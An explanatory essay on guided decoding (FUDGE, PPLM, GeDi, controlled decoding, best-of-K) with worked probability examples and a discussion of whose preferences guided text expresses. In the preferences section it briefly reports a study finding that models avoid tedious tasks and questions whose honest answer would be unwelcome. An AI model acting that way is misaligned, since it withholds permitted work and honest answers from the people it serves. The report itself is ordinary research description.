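# Steering language models with classifiers and reward models during decoding, and whose preferences the text expresses

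## How a guide changes the choice of each token

Guided decoding is a family of methods for controlling what a language model writes without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. A second program, usually another neural network, scores the possible continuations at each point in the text, and those scores raise or lower the probabilities that the language model computed. Researchers have used such methods to make text more formal, less toxic, more cheerful or closer to what human raters like. The main alternative is fine-tuning, which trains the weights further. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off: a fine-tuned model runs efficiently but leaves little room to change the standard it was trained to meet, while guided decoding leaves that choice open until the text is generated.

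We call the language model being steered the base model, written π0, and the program that supplies the scores the guide. Because both influence every word, guided text also raises the philosophical question of whose preferences, if any, it expresses.

### From a trained network to a text

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given a prefix, which is the prompt plus the response so far, the network computes a real number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results are positive and sum to 1. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prefix before it.

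A language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule then chooses one. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this choice as a separate decision problem with its own loss function, which measures how bad each choice is. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the network again. Temperature sampling first divides all the logits by a constant. A small constant brings the result closer to greedy decoding, while a large one makes the tokens closer to equally likely. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes all these rules as ways of selecting a distribution to draw from, with greedy decoding as the case where a single token has all the probability.

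The decoding rule matters because a model's most probable output can be useless. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of decoding methods by Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), reports that when machine translation researchers searched exactly for the most probable output, they often found the empty string. The survey compares this to flipping a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The single most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but that sequence is not typical. The same weights can therefore produce an empty string under one rule and a usable translation under another, so any claim about what a model writes assumes a decoding rule.

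### Multiplying in the guide

The guide's scores enter after the base model has computed its probabilities and before the rule picks a token. In its general form the calculation is

new probability of token v ∝ π0(v | prefix) × (guide's weight for v)^λ

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each token's product is divided by the sum of the products for all tokens to give its probability. The exponent λ is the guidance strength. When λ = 0, the guide has no effect and the probabilities are those of the base model. Because logarithms turn products into sums, adding λ times the logarithm of the guide's weight to each token's logit and then applying softmax gives the same result. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the rule in this additive form, as the base model's log-probability plus a weighted score.

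In a simplified example, the prefix is "The film was" and the vocabulary has only three words. The guide is a classifier that estimates, for each candidate word, the chance that the finished review will be positive. The guidance strength is 1.

| Next token | Base probability | Chance of a positive finished review | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
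| fine | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| superb | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

The products sum to 0.38, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. Under greedy decoding, the guide changes the base model's choice from "dull" to "superb". Under sampling with the guide, "dull" still appears in about one of eight draws. If the classifier's estimates are right, the sum is also the chance that the base model, continuing without the guide, will write a positive review. Guiding only this token raises that chance to 0.64. Doubling λ to 2 changes the three token probabilities to about 0.02, 0.31 and 0.67.

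In the guide's column, "dull" has a chance of 0.1 rather than zero because the number concerns the finished text, and a review that begins "The film was dull for ten minutes, and then" can still end with praise. This is the central idea of *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021), whose classifier reads an incomplete text and predicts whether the completed one will have the desired attribute. The paper illustrates one step with formality, weighing "want", "prefer" and other candidates by how likely each is to lead to a formal sentence. If such a classifier is accurate and λ is 1, the multiplication is Bayes' rule and yields exactly the base model's distribution conditional on the attribute.

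Yang and Klein's method requires only the base model's output logits and a guide that divides text into the same tokens. Even the logits can be hard to get, because commercial services increasingly withhold next-token probabilities, as Welleck and colleagues note. In that case, only the company that runs the model can apply this kind of guide.

In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) describe a case much like the film review. They wanted positive continuations of negative openings, one of which was "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ...". Their language model, already trained for this task, gave "bad" the highest probability as the next word, and the continuation was negative. They then combined a guide that scored partial texts with a search a few tokens ahead, a more elaborate procedure than a single multiplication. This made "person" the most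 likely next word, and the continuation was positive. Across the test set, the procedure raised the share of texts with the desired sentiment by 34 percentage points when the target was positive and by 26 when it was negative, compared with ordinary sampling from the same language model.

### Reward and distance from the base model

A sentiment classifier is built for a yes-or-no question. Many guides are based on a more general standard, a reward, which is a number that rates a finished text by some criterion. The criterion can be trivial, such as length, which Mudgal and colleagues rewarded in one experiment by using the logarithm of the number of tokens as the score. In other experiments they used a reward model, a network trained on pairs of responses to give a higher score to the one people judged better.

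Such a reward is given only at the token that ends the text, so a guide that works token by token needs an estimate of how an unfinished text will turn out. A value function provides this estimate, which is the expected reward for a prefix if the base model writes the rest.

Nothing in the reward for length keeps the text readable, and the same worry applies, less comically, to rewards learned from people. Researchers therefore also measure how far the guided probabilities have moved from the base model's. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. With q for the guided distribution over the next token, it is

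KL(q ‖ π0) = Σ q(v) × log( q(v) / π0(v) ), summed over all tokens v

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as q puts more probability on tokens that are unlikely under the base model. In the film example, it is 0.34 at λ = 1 and 0.75 at λ = 2 (using natural logarithms). The divergence between two distributions over complete responses equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token.

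Mudgal and colleagues balance these two quantities with an objective that takes λ times the expected gain in value and subtracts the KL divergence. Exactly one next-token distribution maximises this objective, and it is proportional to the base model's probability times the exponential of λ times the value. The product form is therefore optimal once someone has chosen a reward, a λ and this measure of distance, but this result doesn't establish whether the reward was a good one.

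### Steering, blocking and selecting

A guide of this kind changes how likely each token is, but any token with a non-zero probability and a non-zero weight can still appear. Yang and Klein acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee the desired attribute in every output.

Blocking rules out a token or a whole text. If an operator bans the word "dull", the probabilities in the film example become 0.6 for "fine" and 0.4 for "superb", the same 3 to 2 ratio as before. Welleck and colleagues describe stricter versions, such as a parser that allows only tokens that keep the output in a valid data format. A safety filter that checks a response and withholds it from the user blocks the whole text. In the formula, a ban is a guide whose weights are all 0 or 1, so blocking is mathematically close to steering. The difference is larger in practice, because a ban guarantees that one token is excluded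 but doesn't help choose among the others.

Selecting among complete responses does not change how the base model chooses each token. In best-of-N, the standard method, the base model generates N complete responses at its ordinary probabilities, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Mudgal and colleagues also tried a hybrid that samples several short blocks of tokens, keeps the block with the best score and continues from there. This amounts to guided decoding because the scores affect the response while it is still being generated.

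### Three senses of "preference"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". When we say that the guided reviewer prefers praise, as is natural, this definition leaves open the hard question of which thing, if any, is the agent. The word "preference" also covers at least three different facts about a system.

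A reward function is a written ranking of texts, because it gives every text a number. The ranking is complete, meaning that any two texts can be compared, and transitive, meaning that if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Any ranking by numbers has these properties, but a person's preferences may not, and the encyclopedia gives cases in which they plausibly run in a circle. A reward model fitted to human judgements will therefore impose an order that the raters may never have had. A written ranking can also exist without anyone or anything acting on it. For example, a reward for length ranks long responses above short ones even if no model ever uses it to generate text.

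A preference can also be an output pattern, a regularity in what a system produces or picks. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far, but the idea suits language models, whose choices are easier to record than any mental states they may have. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) defines preferences as stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks. The researchers made 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. They found, among other things, that models avoid tedious work and questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. In this sense, a reviewer that writes "superb" 47% of the time and "dull" 13% of the time has a preference, whatever the cause.

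Even without a guide, it can be unclear whose preferences a text expresses. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the preferences a model displays belong to the persona it adopts (the character whose words it is producing) rather than to the model.

The most demanding sense is a pursued goal. In *The Principles of Psychology*, finished in 1890, James (1918) compares iron filings near a magnet with Romeo. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card forever, but if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it. Romeo changes his path to reach a fixed end, whereas the filings follow a fixed path and whether they arrive is an accident. This suggests testing whether a system adapts its behaviour to changed circumstances so that the result stays the same. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness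 in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies a similar test by changing the layout of a grid world while keeping its difficulty constant. Failure alone proves little, since a system may pursue a goal but be bad at reaching it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures how far a model uses the abilities it has towards a goal it has been given.

There is decent evidence that a model's outputs can follow a consistent pattern without the model pursuing a corresponding goal. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries. A ranking fitted to each model's choices predicted its further choices with 94% accuracy on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition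 whose sponsor would fund some outcome if the entry won. Blind judges (also language models) favoured the entry written for a high-ranked outcome over the one written for a low-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after a plain exhortation to make an effort won 76.8% of their comparisons, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognise it. The experiment covers only the quality of four kinds of writing, and a model might pursue an outcome by some other route, but the results show that a consistent ranking of choices is not enough to infer a goal behind them.

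Some philosophers doubt that anyone can objectively establish which goals a system pursues. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) discuss a mouse that makes its way through a maze to a piece of cheese. The mouse may want this cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its run through the maze fits all three. Further experiments would require deciding which differences count. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness measures how well a formal model fits the system. If they are right, whether a guided language model pursues a goal depends partly on how one describes it, unlike how often the word "superb" appears in its reviews.

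### The question of ownership

In the reviewer example, the base model favours "dull" and the guided output favours "superb". The preference in that output could belong to the guide, with the base model supplying the language in which the guide's ranking takes effect. It could belong to the base model, with the guide bringing out one of the many dispositions the base model already contained. Or it could belong to the combined system, even though neither part has it alone. The answer may differ for a written ranking, an output pattern and a pursued goal. The three possibilities also suggest different expectations about what should happen when someone removes the guide, attaches it to another base model, or fine-tunes the base model on the same reward and compares the results.

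## Classifiers as guides

The simplest guides are classifiers that answer a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether it is positive, formal, free of insults, or about space. They are a good first test of whose preferences guided text expresses, because Bayes' rule gives exactly how an ideal classifier should change the base model's probabilities.

### Conditioning on an attribute

Let x be the prefix, v a candidate for the next token and a the attribute. There are two ways to work out the chance that the next token is v and the finished text has the attribute, and they must agree:

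P(v | x) × P(a | x, v) = P(a | x) × P(v | x, a)

Dividing both sides by P(a | x) gives Bayes' rule for the next token:

P(v | x, a) = P(v | x) × P(a | x, v) / P(a | x)

The denominator is the same for every v (in the film example it was 0.38, the sum of the products), so P(v | x, a) ∝ P(v | x) × P(a | x, v). Statisticians call this conditioning on the attribute.

When a program does this at every token, most of the factors cancel, because P(a | x, v) at one token becomes the denominator at the next. For a complete text X, what remains is

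P(X | a) = π0(X) × P(a | X) / P(a)

where P(a) is the chance, before the response begins, that the base model's response will have the attribute.

The derivation works only if a is a fact about the finished text, which is why "dull" kept a chance of 0.1 in the film example. A classifier that scores the text so far would remove nearly all the reviews that begin with "dull" and end with praise. It would also not favor a neutral word that prepares for a desired one later. Researchers began with guides that score single words and took several years to build ones that predict the finished text.

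### Scores for words

*Hafez* (Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues, 2017) generated poetry by enforcing metre and rhyme with a fixed network of permitted word sequences and leaving the choice of words to a small language model. To control style, it added a weighted sum of features to each word's log-probability. The features included whether the word was a curse word, whether it started with the same consonant sound as the previous word, and its sentiment score from a ready-made list. If the user had requested a word, its log-probability was raised by 5, which amounts to multiplying its probability by e⁵, or about 148. This technique became known as weighted decoding.

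Users could move sliders to change most of the weights, and they rated the resulting poems from one to five stars. In 71% of 62 completed sessions, the user rated at least one adjusted poem higher than the default poem. The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings for each weight and set the new default at its peak. When 29 people compared poems made with the old and new defaults, they preferred the new ones 59% of the time. The gain is modest, but the guide here already included a ranking learned from readers.

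Weighted decoding is limited because few attributes belong to single words. *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) raised the scores of question words to make a chatbot ask more questions. Too high a weight produced replies such as "Who? When? How?", while a negative weight discouraged harmless statements like "I'm learning how to knit". The paper also rewarded rare words to make replies less bland. When the user mentioned studying law, the unweighted reply was "That sounds like a lot of fun!", and a weight of 3 added a sensible follow-up question. At 7 the reply was "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and at 10 it was gibberish. The weight at which replies stopped making sense varied between examples, so no single weight was safe for all of them.

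See and colleagues compared weighted decoding with conditional training, which fine-tunes the model on examples labelled with the attribute. When used to control how rare the words were, conditional training offered a narrower range but kept the replies appropriate. It barely worked for making replies relevant to the user's last remark, while weighted decoding could do this. When asked about going for coffee, the chatbot with weighted decoding replied that it usually went to Starbucks, while the one without it mentioned playing the piano.

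### Changing the hidden states

A list of space words does nothing for a related word that is missing from the list. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, tried to get round this with a method known as PPLM, which acts inside the base model. As a language model processes a text, it stores intermediate numbers for each token and uses them when it predicts later tokens. Unlike the weights, these hidden states are specific to the text. PPLM proceeds as follows for each new token:

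1. The base model processes the prefix, and a classifier scores the result for the attribute.
2. The program computes the gradient of that score, which is the direction in which a small change in the stored numbers would raise the score fastest.
3. It moves the stored numbers in that direction, usually in three to ten small steps, with a penalty for KL divergence from the unmodified model.
4. The base model runs again with the altered numbers and produces new token probabilities. The program blends them with the original ones and draws a token.

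The classifier can be tiny. Dathathri and colleagues used a word list for topics and, for sentiment, a single layer with about a thousand parameters per attribute, attached to a language model with 345 million. They warn that without the penalty and the blending, the text quickly becomes unrealistic while still scoring well on the classifier.

Human annotators judged 11.1% of the base model's passages to be on the intended topic, against 46.9% with PPLM. In a direct comparison, weighted decoding reached 35.7% and PPLM combined with best-of-N selection reached 47.8%. PPLM's passages also contained more topical words that were not on the list of target words, which suggests that changing the hidden states affected more than those words.

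Steering did less well on sentiment. The base model produced the target sentiment 19.3% of the time, and PPLM raised this to 39.6%, but best-of-N selection from the unguided model gave 41.5%. Combining both methods gave 73.7%. Steering alone also lowered the fluency rating from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5. To reduce toxicity, PPLM followed the gradient in the opposite direction. This cut the share of toxic texts from 63.6% to 4.6% after prompts designed to provoke racist output. With three ordinary prompts that each named an ethnic or religious group, the share fell from 10% to 6% for one and from 12% to 4% for another, but rose from 8% to 10% for the third.

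PPLM takes the product of π0 and a classifier as its starting point, but it nudges hidden states towards a higher score rather than computing that product. For the sentiment classifier, it considers only the effect of the next token. It also needs careful tuning. Tsai, Oraby and colleagues (2021) found in *Style Control for Schema-Guided Natural Language Generation* that PPLM tended to produce ungrammatical or endlessly repeating text when its settings were wrong.

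### A classifier made from a language model

Computing the product directly with an ordinary classifier takes tens of thousands of runs for each token, because finding P(a | x, v) for every v requires appending each word in the vocabulary to the prefix and running the classifier on the result. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2021) reduced this to two runs.

Krause and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on labelled texts, putting a code for the label before each text. The model learned to predict different next-token probabilities for positive and negative film reviews. Running it once with each code gives two probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, and Bayes' rule converts these into the chance that the text is positive. In the paper's toy example, which continues the prefix "The party was", "amazing" has a probability of 0.09 under the positive code and 0.01 under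 the negative one, so its score is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9. "Cinematic", a common word in film reviews of both kinds, has a probability of 0.2 under each code and therefore scores 0.5. The score thus reflects sentiment rather than film vocabulary. When the researchers generated text directly from the fine-tuned model, it tended to turn the openings of book chapters into film reviews, but when they used it to guide GPT-2, it controlled sentiment on many subjects.

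The probability that a language model assigns to an unfinished text includes every way the model might finish it, so in principle GeDi predicts the label of the finished text from the text so far. However, its prediction is based on endings typical of labelled film reviews, whereas the exact rule requires the endings that the base model would write.

The score also became too extreme on long texts. Suppose that each of the first 99 tokens was 1.2 times as likely under the positive code. The odds that the text is positive are then 1.2⁹⁹, or about 69 million to one, so the score is practically 1 whether the next word is "amazing" or "awful". A perfect predictor could be right to be this certain, but a trained model's small errors multiply along with the evidence. Krause and colleagues therefore took the t-th root of each text probability after t tokens, which averages the evidence instead of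 accumulating it.

With this correction, a single word hardly affects the score. In the same example, "amazing" as the hundredth token would score about 0.55 and "awful" about 0.54. Krause and colleagues restored the contrast by raising each score to a power ω greater than 1. The preprint, *GeDi* (2020), used ω = 30, which makes the raised score for "amazing" about 1.8 times that for "awful". GeDi also gives zero probability to some of the lowest-scoring tokens, so it combines steering with blocking. Tsai and colleagues found a similar weakness when making a dialogue system more polite or positive. A classifier that scored the whole text so far often changed the probabilities too little, and one that scored only the next word worked better. Neither classifier predicted the finished text, so the result doesn't show that looking ahead doesn't help.

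GeDi had a large speed advantage over PPLM. With a 345-million-parameter model guiding it, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 unguided and 3.116 with PPLM. Krause and colleagues also reported that GeDi made the text from both GPT-2 and GPT-3 much less toxic without making it less fluent.

### Predicting the finished text

Yang and Klein trained the FUDGE classifier directly on the question that conditioning poses. They took each labelled text, cut it off after every token and gave all the resulting prefixes the label of the complete text. From many such examples, the classifier learns how often a prefix leads to the attribute. (The same training also makes it an estimator of expected reward, which links FUDGE to value functions.)

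One task was to complete a rhyming couplet from a Shakespeare sonnet. The second line had to have ten syllables in the right metre, rhyme with the first line and end a sentence. Yang and Klein trained a classifier for each requirement on ten million texts generated by their base model, a medium-sized GPT-2, and added the classifiers' log-probabilities to the base model's logits. In one case, the line had to rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables the program could have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable. A classifier that scored only the text so far would have had no basis for favouring "pretty".

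The table gives their results for couplets and for a topic task modelled on the one in the PPLM paper. A rule-based program checked the couplets. The topic score is the average number of different words per text that appear on a list of topical words withheld from the guide.

| Method | Successful couplets | Withheld topical words per text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 0.22 |
| Fine-tuned model | 21% | 0.28 |
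| Weighted decoding | not tested | 0.14 |
| PPLM | 0% | 0.48 |
| FUDGE | 44% | 0.59 |

Shakespeare's own lines passed the couplet test only 45% of the time, mainly because the program rejected old pronunciations and loose rhymes. Human raters also preferred FUDGE on topic control, judging 74% of its texts to be on topic against 45% of PPLM's in the same comparison, with similar fluency.

The third task was to translate informal Spanish speech into more formal English. FUDGE raised the average formality score only from 0.45 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its translations matched human references slightly better than the base model's did (17.96 against 16.98 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping phrases). A separate program that rewrote the translations in a formal style reached 0.96 for formality, but its BLEU score fell to 7.87 because the rewriting lost much of the meaning. One would expect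 conditioning to produce a small change like FUDGE's, since the translation model has few probable ways to make a given sentence more formal.

Later work tried to estimate P(a | x, v) more accurately. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) treats both GeDi and FUDGE as approximations to the expected attribute probability, the chance of the attribute averaged over possible endings. Its classifier is simpler, with each token contributing separately. The method generally reduced toxicity more than the earlier methods and kept the text comparably fluent. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) also models the possible endings in a form that makes calculation easy. Other later methods replaced the yes-or-no attribute with a graded reward, or the classifier with a pair of contrasting language models.

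None of the older methods is clearly the best overall. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* collects toxicity results for a large version of GPT-2 on two measures, the average toxicity of the worst continuation and the probability of a toxic one. FUDGE lowers the average from 0.385 to 0.302 but raises the probability from 0.254 to 0.371. PPLM appears worse than no guide on both measures, contrary to most of its original results, so the figures may come from experiments with different set-ups. GPT-2 is also far weaker than current models, so a method that helps it may do little for them.

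### Is conditioning a preference?

Suppose the classifier is perfect, the exponent is 1 and the finished text determines whether the attribute is present. P(a | X) is then 1 for a positive review and 0 for any other. In the film example, every positive review becomes 1/0.38, or about 2.6, times as probable as before, and every other review becomes impossible. If one positive review was three times as probable as another under the base model, it still is, so the classifier adds no preference among positive reviews. Yang and Klein point out that the same distribution could come from rejection sampling, in which complete texts are generated and those without the attribute are thrown away until one has it.

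Conditioning raises the probability of "superb" from 0.2 to 0.47 without changing the relative probabilities of the positive reviews. The base model already writes a positive review beginning with "superb" 18% of the time and one beginning with "fine" 15% of the time, and conditioning keeps this ratio. "Superb" overtakes "fine" because more of its reviews are positive, and conditioning keeps only those.

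Conditioning is also the smallest possible change that guarantees the attribute. For any distribution q that produces only positive reviews,

KL(q ‖ π0) = KL(q ‖ π0 conditioned on a) + log(1 / P(a))

The first term on the right is zero only when q is the conditioned distribution, so the minimum divergence is log(1/0.38), or 0.97. Any other distribution that produces only positive reviews has a larger divergence, because it also changes their relative probabilities.

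Raising the exponent to 2 does that, giving "dull", "fine" and "superb" probabilities of about 0.02, 0.31 and 0.67. If the exponent returns to 1 after this token, every finished review is still positive. Consider three positive reviews that the base model would write equally often, starting with "superb", "fine" and "dull". The first is now 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as probable as the second and nine times as probable as the third. The divergence rises to 1.09, but the share of positive reviews cannot rise, because it was already 100% under exact conditioning. The larger exponent only favors openings that are more likely to lead to praise. Squaring P(a | X) for finished texts would change nothing, because its value is always 0 or 1, so the exponent matters only when it is applied to predictions about unfinished texts.

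Yang and Klein chose not to raise the strength in this way because it departs from Bayes' rule. They did compromise on their topic task, where conditioning on every word in a topic list would require all of them to appear. They scaled down the log-probabilities to represent a random choice of four words, which gives each word's classifier an exponent below 1. GeDi's exponent and root both depart from the rule, and TRACE has an optional transformation that enforces the attribute more strictly but makes the text somewhat less fluent. With imperfect classifiers, such adjustments may be the only way to get enough of the attribute, but the resulting distribution is no longer the base model's distribution conditioned on the attribute.

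Even exact conditioning arguably expresses a preference, because someone decided what counts as having the attribute. Krause and colleagues note that annotators often disagree about toxicity, and that existing classifiers overestimate the toxicity of texts mentioning racial minorities or sexual orientations. Conditioning on "not toxic" with such a classifier would make those texts rarer, whatever they said. Disagreement among annotators also undermines the claim that texts with the attribute keep their relative odds. If the classifier reproduces the share of raters who would call a review positive, P(a | X) might be 0.9 for one review and 0.6 for another. At an exponent of 1, conditioning would then multiply the odds of the first review relative to the second by 1.5, favoring the one that more raters would call positive.

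The reply is that a classification doesn't say which class is better. Swapping GeDi's two codes makes it steer towards negative reviews instead of positive ones, and Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that a model for reducing toxicity could be used to produce it. The operator supplies the ranking by choosing the direction. When the attribute is clear-cut, such as whether a line has ten syllables, this ranking has only two levels, and the base model alone determines the relative probabilities of texts in the upper one. The reply is convincing for syllables but much weaker for toxicity, where the annotators' values help determine which texts reach the upper level and, if the scores are graded, how strongly each one is favoured.

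## Value functions as guides

A classifier handles yes-or-no attributes, but much of what people want from a text, such as a helpful answer or a complete summary, comes in degrees. Controlled decoding, introduced by Mudgal and colleagues, works with any numerical reward. Its guide predicts an average reward, whereas FUDGE's classifier predicts the chance of an attribute.

### From a reward to a rule

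The reward r comes only at the end of the text, so the guide uses the value function V(x), the expected reward if the base model writes everything after the prefix x. In the film example, suppose a positive review has a reward of 1 and any other review has a reward of 0. Then V is 0.38 for "The film was", and it becomes 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 if the next word is "dull", "fine" or "superb".

Suppose that a new distribution q draws the next token and the base model then finishes the text alone. Mudgal and colleagues call the resulting change in expected reward the advantage of q:

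A(q) = Σ q(v) V(x, v) − V(x), summed over all tokens v

The base model's own advantage is zero, because V(x) is already the average of the V(x, v) under its probabilities. To gain anything, q has to depart from the base model, and the objective charges for the departure:

J(q) = λ A(q) − KL(q ‖ π0)

Now let q*(v) = π0(v | x) exp(λV(x, v)) / Z, where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the objective gives

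J(q) = log Z − λV(x) − KL(q ‖ q*)

Only the last term depends on q. The divergence is zero when q = q* and positive otherwise, so q* is the only solution. At λ = 4, q* gives "dull", "fine" and "superb" probabilities of 0.07, 0.22 and 0.71, which raises the expected reward from 0.38 to 0.76.

The proof is sound, but it concerns one token at a time. It assumes that the base model finishes the text alone, whereas in practice the guide acts again at the next token. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their objective is more restrictive than the usual one for whole texts.

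### Learning the values

Nobody can average over every possible ending, so a network called the prefix scorer learns V from examples. Mudgal and colleagues trained it in two ways.

The first, CD-FUDGE, follows Yang and Klein in training on every prefix of a finished text, but it uses the text's reward as the target and squared error as the loss. Although a single response's reward is a poor estimate of the average, the prediction that minimizes squared error over many responses is their mean, which is the value function. Mudgal and colleagues prove that this training converges to the value function under some regularity conditions, provided that the base model wrote the responses. Training on text from another source would teach the scorer to predict the average reward of that source's continuations instead.

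The second method, CD-Q, relies on an identity named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Before the text ends, the value of a prefix is the average value one token later:

V(x) = Σ π0(v | x) V(x, v)

At the end of the text, V equals the reward. During training, the program computes the right-hand side from the scorer's current estimates, holds the result fixed as a target and moves V(x) towards it. For "The film was", CD-FUDGE would use a target of 0 or 1, depending on the outcome of one sampled review, while CD-Q would use 0.38 if its estimates for the three longer prefixes were correct. CD-Q can learn from responses that the base model did not write, because the base model's probabilities enter through the average. However, it needs access to those probabilities throughout training, and its targets are only as accurate as its current estimates.

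With either method, the scorer learns how the base model tends to finish a text. If a base model always followed a dull opening with praise, "dull" would have a high value under the same reward. The guide's scores for unfinished texts therefore reflect both the reward and the base model's tendencies, even before they are multiplied by π0.

### Tokens and blocks

The most direct way to use the scorer is to add λV to the base model's logits at every token, following the theorem, and sample from the result. In the alternative, the blockwise hybrid, the program samples K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one the scorer rates highest, and repeats. K then controls the strength of guidance in place of λ, since K = 1 leaves the base model unguided and a larger K selects more strongly. When one block is as long as the whole response, the method becomes best-of-K.

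Best-of-K must finish all K responses before the user sees anything, whereas a blockwise program can show text every M tokens. The blockwise program can also need far fewer samples. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, explain why with a worst case. If the target distribution at most doubles the probability of any next token, it may still multiply the probability of a text of H tokens by 2^H. The number of attempts needed then grows like 2^H for a program that can only accept or reject complete texts, but roughly in proportion to H for one that has exact values and works token by token. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) finds the same contrast in an idealised case where the reward is a sum of separate contributions from each symbol.

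### Length, helpfulness and summaries

Mudgal and colleagues tested both uses with PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, as the base model, and fine-tuned their prefix scorers from it. They plotted each method's gain against its KL divergence from the base model, so that no method could look better merely by moving further from that model. The comparison included best-of-K and three methods of fine-tuning on a reward or on preferences (PPO, DPO and IPO).

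The first experiment rewarded length, because a program can count tokens exactly, which avoids the errors of a learned reward model. The prompts were Reddit conversations, and the reward was log(T/1024) for a response of T tokens. Controlling every token gave longer responses than the three fine-tuning methods did at the same divergence. Blockwise CD-Q did better still, and with six samples per block (K = 6) it produced about the same length and divergence as best-of-50.

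This ratio is less surprising given that the divergence of best-of-K is at most log K − (K − 1)/K, a bound that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) also uses to compare best-of-K with the tilted distribution. For blocks, the bound applies once per block. It is 2.93 for best-of-50 and 2.88 for three blocks at K = 6, so the two methods select about equally strongly.

Blockwise CD-FUDGE did much worse on length. When Mudgal and colleagues used both scorers to predict the length of finished responses, CD-FUDGE's predictions were far noisier. They suspect this noise caused the worse performance.

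The second experiment used a reward model trained on Anthropic's collection of paired chatbot responses, in which people had marked the more helpful or less harmful response in each pair. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, compared the guided responses with the base model's. Controlling every token added little. Blockwise control improved results substantially with both scorers, though neither matched best-of-K.

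The scorers' accuracy probably explains part of this. On test pairs from the same collection, the reward model agreed with the human choice 70.9% of the time, CD-Q 63.1% and CD-FUDGE 62.9%. Guessing would give 50%, so the scorers' advantage over chance was only about 60% of the reward model's, even on complete responses. Best-of-K avoids this loss by using the reward model directly. A single token also rarely changes the expected reward by much, so an inaccurate scorer may be unable to tell good tokens from bad ones but still be useful for comparing blocks. In the block-size experiment, smaller blocks generally gave a lower win rate for the same divergence, which fits this explanation. Mudgal and colleagues did not test blocks longer than 32 tokens because these would lose the efficiency gain over best-of-K.

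Blockwise CD-Q beat IPO but fell short of best-of-K at summarizing Reddit posts. This experiment used a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of summaries, with PaLM 2-L again as the judge.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that choosing among four blocks of 16 tokens at a time scored higher than best-of-16 on the lowest of several rewards, using 1,024 prompts from Anthropic's collection. This does not necessarily contradict the results above, because the comparison fixes the number of samples and lets the divergence from the base model vary. A response of 256 tokens contains 16 such blocks, so the bound on its divergence is about 10.2, compared with 1.8 for best-of-16. Choosing by block can therefore give more reward per sample but less reward per unit of divergence.

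### Averaging before or after the exponential

The usual objective for fine-tuning on a reward concerns complete texts. It takes λ times the expected reward and subtracts the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole responses. Its solution is the tilted distribution:

π*(X) = π0(X) exp(λ r(X)) / Z

Under this distribution, the odds between two texts depend only on their odds under the base model and the difference in their rewards. If one text's reward is higher by d, its odds against the other are exp(λd) times its odds under the base model. Texts with equal rewards keep their relative odds.

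Sampling from the tilted distribution token by token requires the total tilted probability of all the texts that continue with each candidate token. Adding these up gives

π*(v | x) ∝ π0(v | x) × E[exp(λr) | x, v]

where E is the average over the endings that the base model would write. Rohatgi and colleagues define the value of a prefix as this average, and *PITA* (2025) derives an equivalent rule by working backwards from the last token. Controlled decoding uses exp(λ E[r | x, v]) instead. It averages the rewards and then takes the exponential, while the exact rule takes the exponential of each reward and then averages. The exponential function curves upwards, so the exact weight is always at least as large, and the two agree only when every ending earns the same reward.

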